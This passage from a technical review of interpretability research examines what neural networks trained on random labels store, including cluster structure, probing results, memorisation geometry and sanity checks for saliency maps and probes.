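However, true class is only a proxy for appearance, and neighbour accuracy doesn't measure clusters. A more direct test would be to save the network's starting weights and cluster the same held-out images at the same layer before and after training, with the same number of clusters. The researcher would then measure how well each set of clusters matches groups of images that people judge to look alike.

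A third network could show where any improvement over the untrained layer came from. It would be left untrained, with random filters drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the trained network's weights, as in Maennel and colleagues' transfer experiment. If it produced the same improvement as the trained network, the statistics of the inputs would be enough to explain it. If only the trained network improved on the untrained layer, training would have added something that the covariance doesn't capture.

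## Whether true categories survive beneath the label clusters

In a deep layer of a network trained on random labels, an image's label cluster is almost unrelated to its true class, but the layer may still encode that class. Cat images might lie close together inside each label cluster, or a single direction might separate cats from ships in all the clusters. Researchers have found true classes beneath label clusters when the labels carried some information about the images. The evidence for fully random labels is weaker, and some of it conflicts.

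### Looking inside one cluster

Suppose a dataset has 400 images, 100 from each of four true classes, and each image has one of four random labels. K-means finds four clusters of 100 images in a deep layer. One of them has this make-up (the numbers are invented):

| Assigned label | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 22 | 24 | 23 | 92 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
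| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

This is a label cluster, since 92 of its images have label A. Because the labels are random, the even mix of true classes can't show whether the layer still separates them. To find out, a researcher can run k-means again on the 92 images with label A and compare the subgroups with the true classes:

| Subgroup | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck |
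|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 16 |

These subgroups have a purity of 70%, compared with about 35% by chance for groups this small, and an adjusted Rand index of 0.36. If the layer had lost the true classes, each subgroup would contain about six images from each class. Shuffling the true classes among the 92 images and rescoring many times gives the exact chance level. Scoring the same images in the same layer before training shows how much of the grouping already existed.

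K-means groups activations by their largest differences, so it can miss a difference between true classes that is small compared with other variation. A probe can find smaller differences because it is fitted to the true classes. Fitting a probe on three clusters and applying it to the fourth also tests whether all the clusters share a direction that separates those classes.

### Merged and split classes

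Yang and colleagues looked for subgroups like these in networks whose labels were only partly arbitrary. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The last-layer activations collapsed into five clusters, but within each cluster, images from the same original class stayed closer to each other than to images from the other class, even after 1,000 epochs.

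They then tried to recover the ten classes without the original labels. They reduced each cluster to two dimensions with t-SNE and split it in two with k-means. They trained a linear classifier on the full activations, using the ten resulting groups as labels. It classified more than 93% of test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten true labels. They used the true classes only to match the groups to class names. Clustering t-SNE coordinates is risky, but a t-SNE artefact could hardly produce 93% accuracy on test images.

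In the experiment where Yang and colleagues split each class at random into two labels, 20 label clusters eventually replaced the ten early groups. At the end of training, the two clusters from the same class were still closer to each other than to the other clusters, so the true class was visible in the distances between label clusters as well as within them.

These effects depend on the architecture. A DenseNet behaved like the ResNet-18, but a VGG network trained on merged classes didn't separate the original classes in its last layer, even early in training. Nguyen and Kornblith did find hidden classes in a VGG-16, most clearly in the first of its three fully connected layers, so a last-layer measurement may miss them.

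Nguyen and Kornblith trained networks on 13 broad categories, each made up of four ImageNet classes, and clustered held-out images within each category. When the four classes belonged together naturally, they were hard to separate. Purity in the VGG-16's second-to-last layer was only 0.37, and giving every image the same class would score about 0.25. When Nguyen and Kornblith assigned the classes to the 13 categories at random, the clusters matched the classes much better, especially near the output. They suggest that if the members of a category have little in common, learning separate features for each class may be the simplest solution.

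Yang and colleagues saw something similar in CIFAR-100. With natural categories, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, while buses and trains were separate from bicycles. Random categories separated the classes better than natural ones did.

Fully random labels are arbitrary in a different way from the labels in these two studies, so they need not preserve true classes even better. In both studies, an image's class entirely or almost entirely determined its label. Every aeroplane had the same merged label, so features for recognising aeroplanes helped the network to predict it. When each image has its own random label, recognising aeroplanes doesn't help, so learning to predict the labels doesn't encourage the network to keep aeroplanes together.

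Nguyen and Kornblith also found that networks trained from different starting weights matched the true classes about equally well, but in most layers grouped different images together. This is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the clusters of a single network.

### Probing networks with partly corrupted labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy trained fully connected networks, small convolutional networks, AlexNets and a ResNet-18 on datasets ranging from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They corrupted 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the labels by redrawing them at random. A redrawn label can match the original by chance, so with ten classes, 80% corruption changes only about 72% of the labels.

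Their minimum-angle subspace probe works as follows:

1. Record a layer's activations for all training images, and group them by the labels chosen for fitting the probe.
2. Add the negative of every activation list, so that each group is centred on zero.
3. For each group, find the perpendicular directions that account for 99% of its variance. Together they span a flat subspace through the origin.
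4. Project a held-out image's activations onto each subspace, and measure the angle between the activations and each projection.
5. Give the image the label with the smallest angle.

For example, suppose the activations are (3, 4), one label's subspace is the horizontal axis, and another's is the vertical axis. The activations are at 53° to the horizontal axis and 37° to the vertical axis, so the probe chooses the second label.

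The researcher can fit this probe with the corrupted labels used in training or with the true ones. The first option uses only information that the network also had, whereas the second supplies information that it never received. These are the test accuracies, in per cent, with the best layer chosen for each probe:

| Network and dataset | Source of the prediction | 20% corrupted | 40% | 60% | 80% |
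|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Network | 87.4 | 73.3 | 54.2 | 32.1 |
| | Probe, corrupted labels | 96.9 | 96.5 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| | Probe, true labels | 97.0 | 96.7 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | Network | 28.4 | 20.5 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| | Probe, corrupted labels | 38.0 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.0 |
| | Probe, true labels | 39.5 | 34.7 | 22.5 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Network | 67.4 | 51.5 | 34.5 | 20.0 |
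| | Probe, corrupted labels | 67.1 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 43.9 |
| | Probe, true labels | 69.4 | 68.1 | 66.7 | 65.8 |

Without corruption, the three networks themselves scored 97.9%, 36.8% and 80.0%.

A probe fitted with mostly wrong labels can still recover the true classes because the errors are spread evenly. At 80% corruption with ten classes, cats are still the most common class among images labelled "cat", at about 28% compared with 8% for each other class. The network, by contrast, has to fit every wrong label individually.

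The best layer varied. In the fully connected network on MNIST, the later layers scored above 80% at the highest partial corruption. At 40% corruption, a probe on its second hidden layer assigned more than 90% of the training images to their true class, even though about 36% of their labels were wrong. In ResNet-18, the best layers were near the input, where there are few label clusters for true classes to survive beneath. Ketha and Ramaswamy didn't measure clustering, so high scores in later layers don't by themselves show that true classes survive inside tight label groups.

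In a follow-up, Ketha and Ramaswamy proved that the subspace probe is quadratic, because it compares sums of squared projections. A quadratic probe might extract information that the network's next layer couldn't easily use, so they built a linear version. It keeps only the main direction v_k for each label k, pointing towards that label's activations, and chooses the label with the largest v_k · h.

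The linear probe was often more accurate than the quadratic one, especially when many labels were corrupted, though not in ResNet-18's early layers. It also usually beat an ordinary linear probe trained to minimise cross-entropy on the corrupted labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that the ordinary probe does worse because it is trained to fit the wrong labels too.

### Scores before training

The subspace probe scored well above chance before training, because an untrained layer roughly preserves the similarities between images and the probe's labels supply the class names. The baseline for a trained layer is therefore the same layer before training, as it is for clusters.

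Some high probe scores may not be a result of training. For the fully connected network on MNIST at 80% corruption, the probe scored 83.4% and the network itself 32.1%, but the same kind of probe scored higher on the untrained network. The follow-up compared the best layers of seven combinations of network and dataset. At 80% corruption, the untrained network beat the trained one in three of the seven, but in only one with the linear probe. At low corruption, training improved the scores in every case.

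Ketha and Ramaswamy also tracked the probe's accuracy during training. In most networks, it rose with the network's own test accuracy. Later the network's test accuracy fell sharply as it memorised the wrong labels, while the probe's accuracy in the best layers fell less and then levelled off. In the earliest ResNet-18 layer they examined, the probe's accuracy hardly changed during training, so learning probably contributed little to its high accuracy there.

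### Information that a network holds but may not use

A probe's score can partly reflect what the probe itself has learned. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained an AlexNet on the true labels of CIFAR-100, then fitted the subspace probe with labels that they had corrupted after training. At 80% corruption, the probe matched these labels on the training images almost five times as often as the network's own outputs did. The network had never received the corrupted labels, so the probe must have stored them. Scores on the images used to fit a probe are therefore poor evidence about a network. Held-out scores avoid this problem, but they don't show that the network uses the information to produce its outputs, even if training added that information.

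In the follow-up, Ketha and Ramaswamy also edited the network itself. For each label k, the linear probe on the last hidden layer computes v_k · h, while the network computes w_k · h + b_k. They replaced each w_k with v_k and set each b_k to zero, so the edited network gave the same predictions as the probe without further training.

When only some labels were corrupted, this edit immediately raised test accuracy in most networks after they had memorised wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy also measured the accuracy of several edited networks on their corrupted training labels. It settled near the share of those labels that were still correct, as it would if the networks now gave most training images their true class. ResNet-18 was an exception, and the edit made it worse at low corruption because no probe on its later layers was more accurate than the network itself.

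The edit shows that one linear layer can recover the true classes from the last hidden layer, and that the corrupted training data are enough to find suitable weights. But because it discards the network's own output weights, it doesn't show what the original output layer did with the activations.

When Ketha and Ramaswamy made the edit at epoch 40 and then trained for another 60 epochs on the corrupted labels, much of the improvement usually disappeared, though often not all. Fitting the wrong labels seems to move the output layer away from the true classes even when it starts out aligned with them. These results come from single runs.

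The weight edit can't show whether the network uses the true classes to tell images apart. A more direct test would remove the differences between true classes from the activations and leave the rest of the network unchanged. If the network then got many more assigned labels wrong than it did when random differences of the same size were removed, it must have been using the true classes.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) studies language models that have memorised some wrong answers to reasoning problems. It tests whether the correct answer is still detectable in the hidden activations when a model gives a memorised wrong one. If the model bypasses its general method on those examples, the correct answer should be missing. The paper uses linear probes and the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to earlier activations. The logit lens requires no fitting, so it can't add information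 of its own. It would be of little help with a fully random-label classifier, because none of that network's outputs stands for a true class.

### Fully random labels

At 100% corruption, a probe fitted with the training labels can't predict true classes better than chance, whatever the layer contains. Suppose we swap "cat" and "ship" in every training label. The new labelling is exactly as probable as the old one, and the network and probe would give the same answers with the two names swapped. A held-out cat is therefore equally likely to get each of the ten labels, so average accuracy is 10%. The same argument applies to the weight edit. Failure of either method isn't evidence that the classes have disappeared, and only a probe fitted with true labels can test for them.

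Ketha and Ramaswamy report these results, in per cent, for such probes on networks trained at 100% corruption:

| Network and dataset | Layer | Random labels fitted | Network's test accuracy | Probe's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Last hidden layer | 100.0 | 9.8 | 95 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | Flattened convolutional output | 83.1 | 10.1 | 69 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | Flattened convolutional output | 97.9 | 1.0 | 4 |

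The MNIST result is the clearest evidence that true classes can remain readable in the last hidden layer of a network that has memorised entirely random labels. However, handwritten digits are easy to classify even from their pixels, so much of the 95% probe accuracy may come from the images themselves. The Fashion-MNIST network, trained on small pictures of clothing, hadn't fitted all its labels. AlexNet's probe accuracy of 4% is above the chance level of 1%, but far below the 15% that the same kind of probe reached at 80% label corruption.

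Ketha and Ramaswamy also report that, with true labels, the probe did better on the trained network than on the untrained one in at least one layer of every model. It could still have done worse on the trained network in other layers, including the deep ones where label clusters form.

Anagnostidis and colleagues found such losses in their ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with fully random labels and no augmentation. The accuracy of their nearest-neighbour probe, also fitted with true labels, dropped to 12.4% at the end of the network. In the next two layers, it fell from 38.4% and 24.2% before training to 10.5%, close to the 10% expected by chance. They call memorisation "malign" when a probe does no better after training than before, as happened in this network.

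Two differences could explain the conflict with the MNIST result. Photographs of one class vary much more than handwritten digits. A nearest-neighbour probe also gives every coordinate equal weight, so variation between individual images can hide a small class difference that a fitted subspace would detect. Ketha and Ramaswamy report no score for a true-label probe on ResNet-18 at 100% corruption, and their convolutional network fitted only 40% of the random labels on CIFAR-10, so their results allow little direct comparison.

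True classes have therefore been recovered from the network's own training labels, or used by an edited output layer, only when the labels were partly corrupted. The subgroups inside collapsed clusters were also found in networks whose labels depended on the true classes. When labels are fully random, whether the true classes survive in the deep layers seems to depend on the dataset and network, and the ResNet18 results suggest that they can be lost almost completely on photographs.

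Even when Anagnostidis and colleagues used augmentation, the probe did no better than chance on the true classes in the projector, the final part of the network, where the random labels became readable. The network held information about both, but mostly in different layers, so the true classes were not hidden beneath the label clusters.

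## How arbitrary labels are stored and what happens on new images

Image classifiers trained on the same random labels disagree about new images, so their label clusters don't reflect a shared rule that applies beyond the training set. But experiments on small networks, where researchers can directly examine how labels are stored, suggest that networks don't store each label as a separate entry in a table either.

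### Twenty networks with the same labels

Attri and Guth trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in each of three conditions. The first set learned the true labels. The second learned random labels, which were the same for all 20 networks. For the third, they kept the original labels but replaced every image with random pixels, so the labels again had nothing to do with the inputs. Networks within a condition differed only in their starting weights, and each trained for at most 100 epochs.

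To compare the networks' predictions, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. On the scale they used, it is 0 for complete certainty and 10 for an even guess among ten labels. The subtraction prevents uncertainty from counting as disagreement. If all 20 networks guess evenly, both terms are 10 and the disagreement is 0. If every network is certain but two networks choose each label, the first term is 10, the second is 0, and the disagreement is 10. Fully confident networks that picked labels at random would score about 8.9 on average, because 20 random picks rarely divide evenly among ten labels.

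Networks trained on true labels disagreed little with one another throughout training, on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks' predictions on the training images diverged for a while during memorisation, then became almost identical. On test images, these networks became more confident as training continued but also disagreed more. Networks trained on random pixels disagreed even more on new inputs.

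### A common rule or twenty different ones

The 20 networks' disagreement on test images is evidence against any labelling rule that depends only on the training images and their labels. For example, a memorising network might give a new image the label of the most similar training image. If all 20 networks did this and judged similarity in the same way, they would pick the same training image and therefore the same label.

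Each network could still have its own nearest-neighbour rule. Suppose a new picture of a white horse is closest to another white horse in one network, and to a brown horse in the same pose in a second network. If the networks were trained on true labels, both would output "horse", but with random labels the two neighbours have the same label only one time in ten. A small difference in which images the networks place close together can therefore lead to different outputs, so disagreement about labels doesn't prove that the networks arrange images very differently.

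Even an individual network may follow such a rule only loosely. Cohen and colleagues found that their network matched a nearest-neighbour vote less closely on test images than on training images.

Networks trained on photographs with random labels may also have a weak tendency to give somewhat similar answers on new images. Attri and Guth report that the predicted labels for test images were uniformly distributed across different starting weights. But they also compared the networks' disagreement with the level expected from 20 equally confident networks choosing labels independently. Networks trained on random pixels came close to this level, while those trained on photographs with random labels stayed below it. This gap is only a hint, because the comparison isn't a formal test and real networks aren't all equally confident.

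### How many passes memorisation takes

The same study measured how many passes through the training set a network needed to reach 95% training accuracy. For n training examples, the results fitted

t(n) = a + b/n

The constant a was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The constant b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions. With b = 75,000, a network learning 3,125 random labels needs 34.7 + 24 = 58.7 passes. These are the values that the formula gives for three sizes of training set:

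| Training examples | True labels | Random labels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 34.3 | 58.7 | 53.4 |
| 12,500 | 16.3 | 40.7 | 35.4 |
| 50,000 | 11.8 | 36.2 | 30.9 |

The number of passes fell as n rose. If the network stored each image and its label independently, adding unrelated images would make no difference and b would be zero. If the images only competed for space, the number of passes would rise. A fall is much more surprising for random labels than for true ones, where each picture of a cat helps the network recognise others. The effect can't depend on features that photographs share, because it also occurred with random pixels.

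There is a less striking explanation, though. The networks trained on batches of 108 examples, so one pass consisted of n/108 updates to the weights. Multiplying the formula by n/108 gives

total updates = a(n/108) + b/108

The last term is between 667 and 722 in every condition. The data therefore look as if each network needed about 700 updates of preparation, whatever the task, and then a fixed number of passes through the training set. With a larger training set, the preparation takes fewer passes, so training on one image needn't help the network learn others in any more specific way. The preparation might consist partly of growth in the output weights, which Yu and Guth found can speed up later memorisation.

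Attri and Guth also tried increasing the batch size in proportion to the training set, which kept the number of updates per pass roughly constant. Larger sets of random labels still needed fewer passes. However, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose by the same factor, so the preparation may have taken fewer updates. With random pixels, the advantage disappeared for the larger training sets, and some networks didn't finish memorising within 100 passes. Attri and Guth ran each setting only once, and they offer the formula as a description of their data rather than a general law.

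Larger sets of random labels still require larger networks. The width needed to memorise them grew roughly as n^0.4, where n is the number of training examples, so doubling the training set required about 32% more width. Since the number of weights in most layers is proportional to the square of the width, this means about 74% more weights. If each label needed a fixed number of weights, doubling the set would require 100% more. The estimate is too rough to show that larger sets really need fewer weights per label, but it suggests that sharing updates during training doesn't reduce that number much.

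### Memorised examples at the corners of a polygon

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained networks whose hidden layer had only two units, so that they could plot every activation as a point on a page. Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, called features, and each feature had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being non-zero. A typical input therefore had about ten active features. The network had to reproduce its input after reducing it to two numbers:

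h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

There are no labels in this task, but a network can still memorise its training examples and fail on new ones.

Each column of W gives the point where one feature would land on its own. When the training set was small, Henighan and colleagues found that these columns were scattered without order, but the activations of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner.

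The polygon works because two inputs with ten active features out of 10,000 rarely share any, so they are nearly perpendicular. The network can assign all the features of one example to the same corner. To reproduce an example, it effectively scores each stored example by the dot product of that example's corner and the input's corner. The correct example always scores highest, and a negative b can push the other scores below zero, where ReLU removes them. With five corners at distance 1 from the centre, the correct score is 1 and the next highest is 0.31. With 100 corners, the next highest is 0.998. The margin shrinks but never reaches zero, so with unlimited numerical precision the network could store any number of perpendicular examples of equal length.

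The geometry changes as the training set grows. Henighan and colleagues measured the share of the hidden space that each example receives:

share of example i = |h_i|² / (sum over all examples j of (u_i · h_j)²)

Here u_i is h_i scaled to length 1. In a polygon with T corners the share is 2/T, for example 0.4 for five examples. Small training sets followed this rule, but sets of several hundred examples did not, and neither of their plots looked orderly. Around this transition, the loss on new inputs rose before it fell. From about 5,000 examples, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. The plot of features was now the orderly one, and it reflected structure that also held for new inputs.

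Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, reproduced the three stages, but his networks learned general features only once the training set had about 20,000 examples. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference. He found that the change came when each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set, and that weight decay didn't affect its timing. In Marius Hobbhahn's replication, *More findings on memorization and double descent*, the switch from memorisation to generalisation happened at the same point for different random seeds.

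In another of Jermyn's experiments, one example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000. The network placed it at one corner of the pentagon, with four general features at the other corners. So a layer can hold a memorised example and general features in the same arrangement.

In random-label networks, activations may therefore look disordered in a plot only because the researcher sorted them by the wrong property. The polygons may not occur in image classifiers, because photographs, as vectors, are far from perpendicular and a classifier doesn't have to reproduce its input.

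### Writing the weights by hand

Someone who understood how a network stores arbitrary labels should be able to write down suitable weights without training it. A public 2026 challenge asked people to do this for a small network with one ReLU layer that must return an arbitrary label for each of many pairs of symbols.

The organisers' own solution gives each label a set of units and chooses the first layer of weights so that those units are silent for every pair with that label. The network then returns the label whose units are all silent. Suppose label A has units 1 and 2, label B has units 2 and 3, and label C has units 1 and 3. A pair with label A silences units 1 and 2 and activates unit 3. Unit 3 belongs to both B and C, so only A's units are all silent, and the network returns A. Sets can overlap, so 20 units provide 15,504 different sets of five. Finding weights that silence the right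 units for every pair at once is the hard part.

At 90% accuracy, trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many pairs as this solution. The ratio fell to about 3.5 when the organisers wrote only the first weights by hand and trained the output weights. Trained networks also seemed to use patterns of active units rather than silent units. One organiser later reported that AI agents had found hand-written solutions that performed about as well as trained networks, but the organiser had not finished checking them.

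Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, give a recipe for a slightly different network. The network has to return a value v for each stored input, or key, k:

1. Draw two tables of random weights, A and G.
2. For any input x, compute Ax and Gx and multiply them entry by entry. Call the result φ(x).
3. For each stored pair, multiply every entry of v by every entry of φ(k). Average these tables over all the pairs, and use the result as the output weights.

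For an input q, the network then returns

output = average over stored pairs of v(φ(k) · φ(q))

This is a weighted vote in which each stored value counts according to how similar its key is to q. With many units, φ(k) · φ(q) is roughly proportional to (k · q)². If all keys have length 1, a key whose cosine with q is 0.1 has 1% of the influence of an exact match.

Each pair adds its own term to the same table of output weights, so no weight belongs to a single pair. Storage can therefore be orderly and still look spread out. The number of weights needed for F pairs grows in proportion to F log F, the best possible rate. The basic recipe still fell short of trained networks by a factor of 6 to 10, although a refined version came within a factor of 3 inside a transformer block.

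*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a smaller gap between trained networks and hand-written solutions that memorise a random table of bits. The trained networks stored about 2 bits per weight, and the best hand-written solution stored 1.58. Matching the trained networks' capacity by hand wouldn't show how they store the bits, because the hand-written solution might work differently.

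Two networks built by this recipe should mostly agree on a new input if they have far more units than they need, because the random choice of A and G then hardly affects the similarities. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on random labels disagreed, so if they also work by a weighted vote, their measures of similarity must differ from network to network.

### Recovering labels from a network's other answers

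In a table of independent entries, knowing some reveals nothing about the others. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether the same is true of the labels a neural network memorises. They trained a "teacher" network to memorise random labels for random inputs. They then trained a "student" network on only some of those inputs, using the teacher's probabilities for every possible label instead of the labels themselves, and tested whether the student could predict the labels the teacher had memorised for the remaining inputs.

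In a small example with three labels, a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the inputs predicted about 50% of the remaining labels correctly. A student trained on the labels alone got about 30%, roughly chance. This is consistent with the argument that nothing can predict a random label the network never trained on, because the teacher had trained on the remaining labels. Those labels had influenced its weights and, through them, its probabilities for all the other inputs.

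The simplest case is a linear network with two labels. It computes one score, w · x, and the sign of the score decides the label. If each input has 1,600 numbers, the teacher has 1,600 weights and can memorise labels for up to about 3,200 inputs, by Cover's theorem. Say it has memorised 2,500, and the student receives its scores for 2,000 of those inputs. Each score gives one equation for the weights, so the student has 2,000 equations for 1,600 unknowns and can work out the teacher's weights exactly. It can then reproduce all 500 remaining labels. In the experiments, where the student saw 80% of the inputs, full recovery began when the teacher had memorised about 2,000 labels, as expected, since 80% of 2,000 is 1,600. When the teacher had memorised fewer, the student recovered only some of the labels.

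With more labels, the result depends on a setting called the temperature, τ, which controls how evenly the teacher's probabilities are spread:

p(k) = exp(z_k/τ) / (sum over all labels j of exp(z_j/τ))

Here z_k is the teacher's score for label k. For scores of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% at τ = 1, and 40%, 33% and 27% at τ = 10. At τ = 0.1, almost all the probability goes to the first label, so the student learns little more than the label. The student can learn more about the other scores at higher temperatures, but at extremely high ones the probabilities become equal and it learns nothing about the scores.

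Students with a hidden ReLU layer could also recover every remaining label in some settings. In some runs this happened suddenly during training, when the student went from only memorising the teacher's probabilities to matching the teacher on all inputs.

Behrens and Zdeborová repeated the test with GPT-2, an early language model. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random labels. Students trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences recovered 21%, 52% and 65% of the remaining labels, compared with about 0.1% by chance. No GPT-2 student recovered all of them. Both this test and the main experiments used artificial data.

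In an earlier workshop paper, *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data*, Behrens (2025) reports that students could also recover labels from the similarities between the teacher's internal representations, and that the effect occurred with randomised real-world data too. She argues for moving beyond "simple key-value views of memory". The similarities matter for clusters because they suggest that the arrangement of some memorised examples contains information about the labels of others.

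These results are consistent with the disagreement between the CIFAR-10 networks. Many different functions can fit the same random labels, and a network's starting weights affect which one it learns. The network's detailed outputs can then be enough for another network to copy that function, including its arbitrary answers for new inputs.

### A rule and its exceptions in one network

The experiments so far used either a rule or random labels, but a network can also learn both together. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, a fraction ε of the training labels are random "facts", and a linear rule determines the rest. The network must recall the facts and apply the rule to new inputs.

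A linear classifier can't do both well, because the weights that follow the rule best get about half of the random labels wrong. The paper shows mathematically how non-linear methods avoid this conflict. It studies methods that compare inputs using a similarity function such as

similarity = μ₁²ρ + μ₂²ρ²

where ρ is the cosine between two inputs, and μ₁ and μ₂ set the strength of the two terms. Two unrelated random inputs with 3,000 numbers each typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in size, so ρ² is only about 0.0003. For an input compared with itself, both ρ and ρ² are 1. The second term therefore links each training input almost exclusively to itself, which allows the method to store that input's label with little effect on others. The first term is also small for any one pair, but it adds up over thousands of examples that follow the same rule, and this is how the method learns the rule.

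For squared-error loss, the best balance is

μ₁/μ₂ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

This ratio is 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and 0.83 when 20% are, so the part that stores individual labels needs more weight as the share of random labels grows. At the best ratio, the method reproduces every random label and has the lowest error on new inputs possible with any similarity function of this kind.

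The paper then tested neural networks on 6,144 CIFAR-10 images. All cats had one label and all dogs the other, while each of 1,228 cars was randomly given one of the two. After training a four-layer convolutional network, the researchers froze its hidden layers and refitted the output layer with penalties of different strengths. The output layer that classified new cats and dogs best still gave every car its assigned label. In a two-layer network with random, untrained features, the output layer that classified new cats and dogs best no longer gave many of the cars their assigned labels.

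The four-layer network passed only 432 numbers to its output layer. Before training, no output layer could fit all the random labels from those numbers, so training must have changed them to make this possible. The experiment doesn't show whether the cars formed label clusters. It is also easy in one respect, because the network could distinguish the randomly labelled images by their appearance. Random labels on some of the cats and dogs would be a harder test, since the network would have to treat similar images differently.

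### Whether memorisation is unstructured

Although random labels have no systematic relation to the images, a network can store them in a structured way. Memorised examples can form a regular polygon, the same weights can store many labels, and a network's answers for some examples can reveal its labels for others.

None of this counts as learned structure, though. Student networks recovered labels that a teacher network had memorised for purely random inputs, where there was no regularity to learn, so the order came from the network and its training. These findings are therefore consistent with memorisation, but they rule out a lookup table with a separate entry for each image.

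## Using random-label networks to test interpretability methods

Interpretability methods are hard to check because researchers rarely know in advance what a network has learned. Random-label networks are a partial exception, because the experimenter knows that no rule connects the training images to their labels. If a method detects such a rule, that result is a false finding, so testing a method on these networks shows how easily it produces them.

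A random-label network still learns some structure from its images. Its first-layer filters adapt to the statistics of image patches, and probes can sometimes recover true classes from its layers. A method that finds edges or colours in the network may well be right. It may even be right about the cause of a single answer. If the network recognises one memorised photograph of a bird by its beak, a method that highlights the beak has found what the network uses. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network gives the same label to other birds with similar beaks.

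### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly matter most to a classifier's answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, adapted Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment to test such maps. Their data randomisation test has four steps:

1. Train a network on the true labels.
2. Train the same architecture on shuffled labels until it fits more than 95% of them.
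3. Compute saliency maps for the same test images in both networks.
4. Compare the maps by eye and by rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

If the maps hardly differ, the method can't explain anything that depends on the relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of medical scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. An explanation that stays the same whether the model was trained on the correct diagnoses or the random ones can't explain how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

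A second test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. Both tests were applied to several methods. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change a label's score. Guided backpropagation also works backwards from the score, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Gradient × input and integrated gradients multiply a gradient by the pixel values.

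| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the map still highlights most of the digit |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |

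Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and GradCAM pass, while guided backpropagation fails, both alone and combined with GradCAM. The methods in the last row are harder to judge. Their maps look convincing for a network trained on random labels, and an analyst could easily accept them as real explanations.

An invented example with four pixels shows why. Two networks have unrelated gradients for the same image:

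| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient, network 1 | Product, network 1 | Gradient, network 2 | Product, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both products highlight pixels 3 and 4, because the dark pixels have a value of zero and so their products are zero. For a white digit on a black background, the map will look like the digit whatever the network has learned. The products differ in sign and somewhat in size, but many displays show only absolute values, which hides the difference in sign. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect when they multiplied ImageNet pictures by random numbers.

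Guided backpropagation fails for another reason. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no network. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which nearby ReLU units are active. The pattern of active units changes at edges even if the filter is random.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe can score well because the activations contain the information or because the probe has learned the task itself. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang gave random labels to the probe instead of the network (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). They studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. The probes had to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 possible tags.

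For the control task, they drew one random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always be a preposition, for example. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are their results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo:

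| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise most of the random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy and made memorising harder. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

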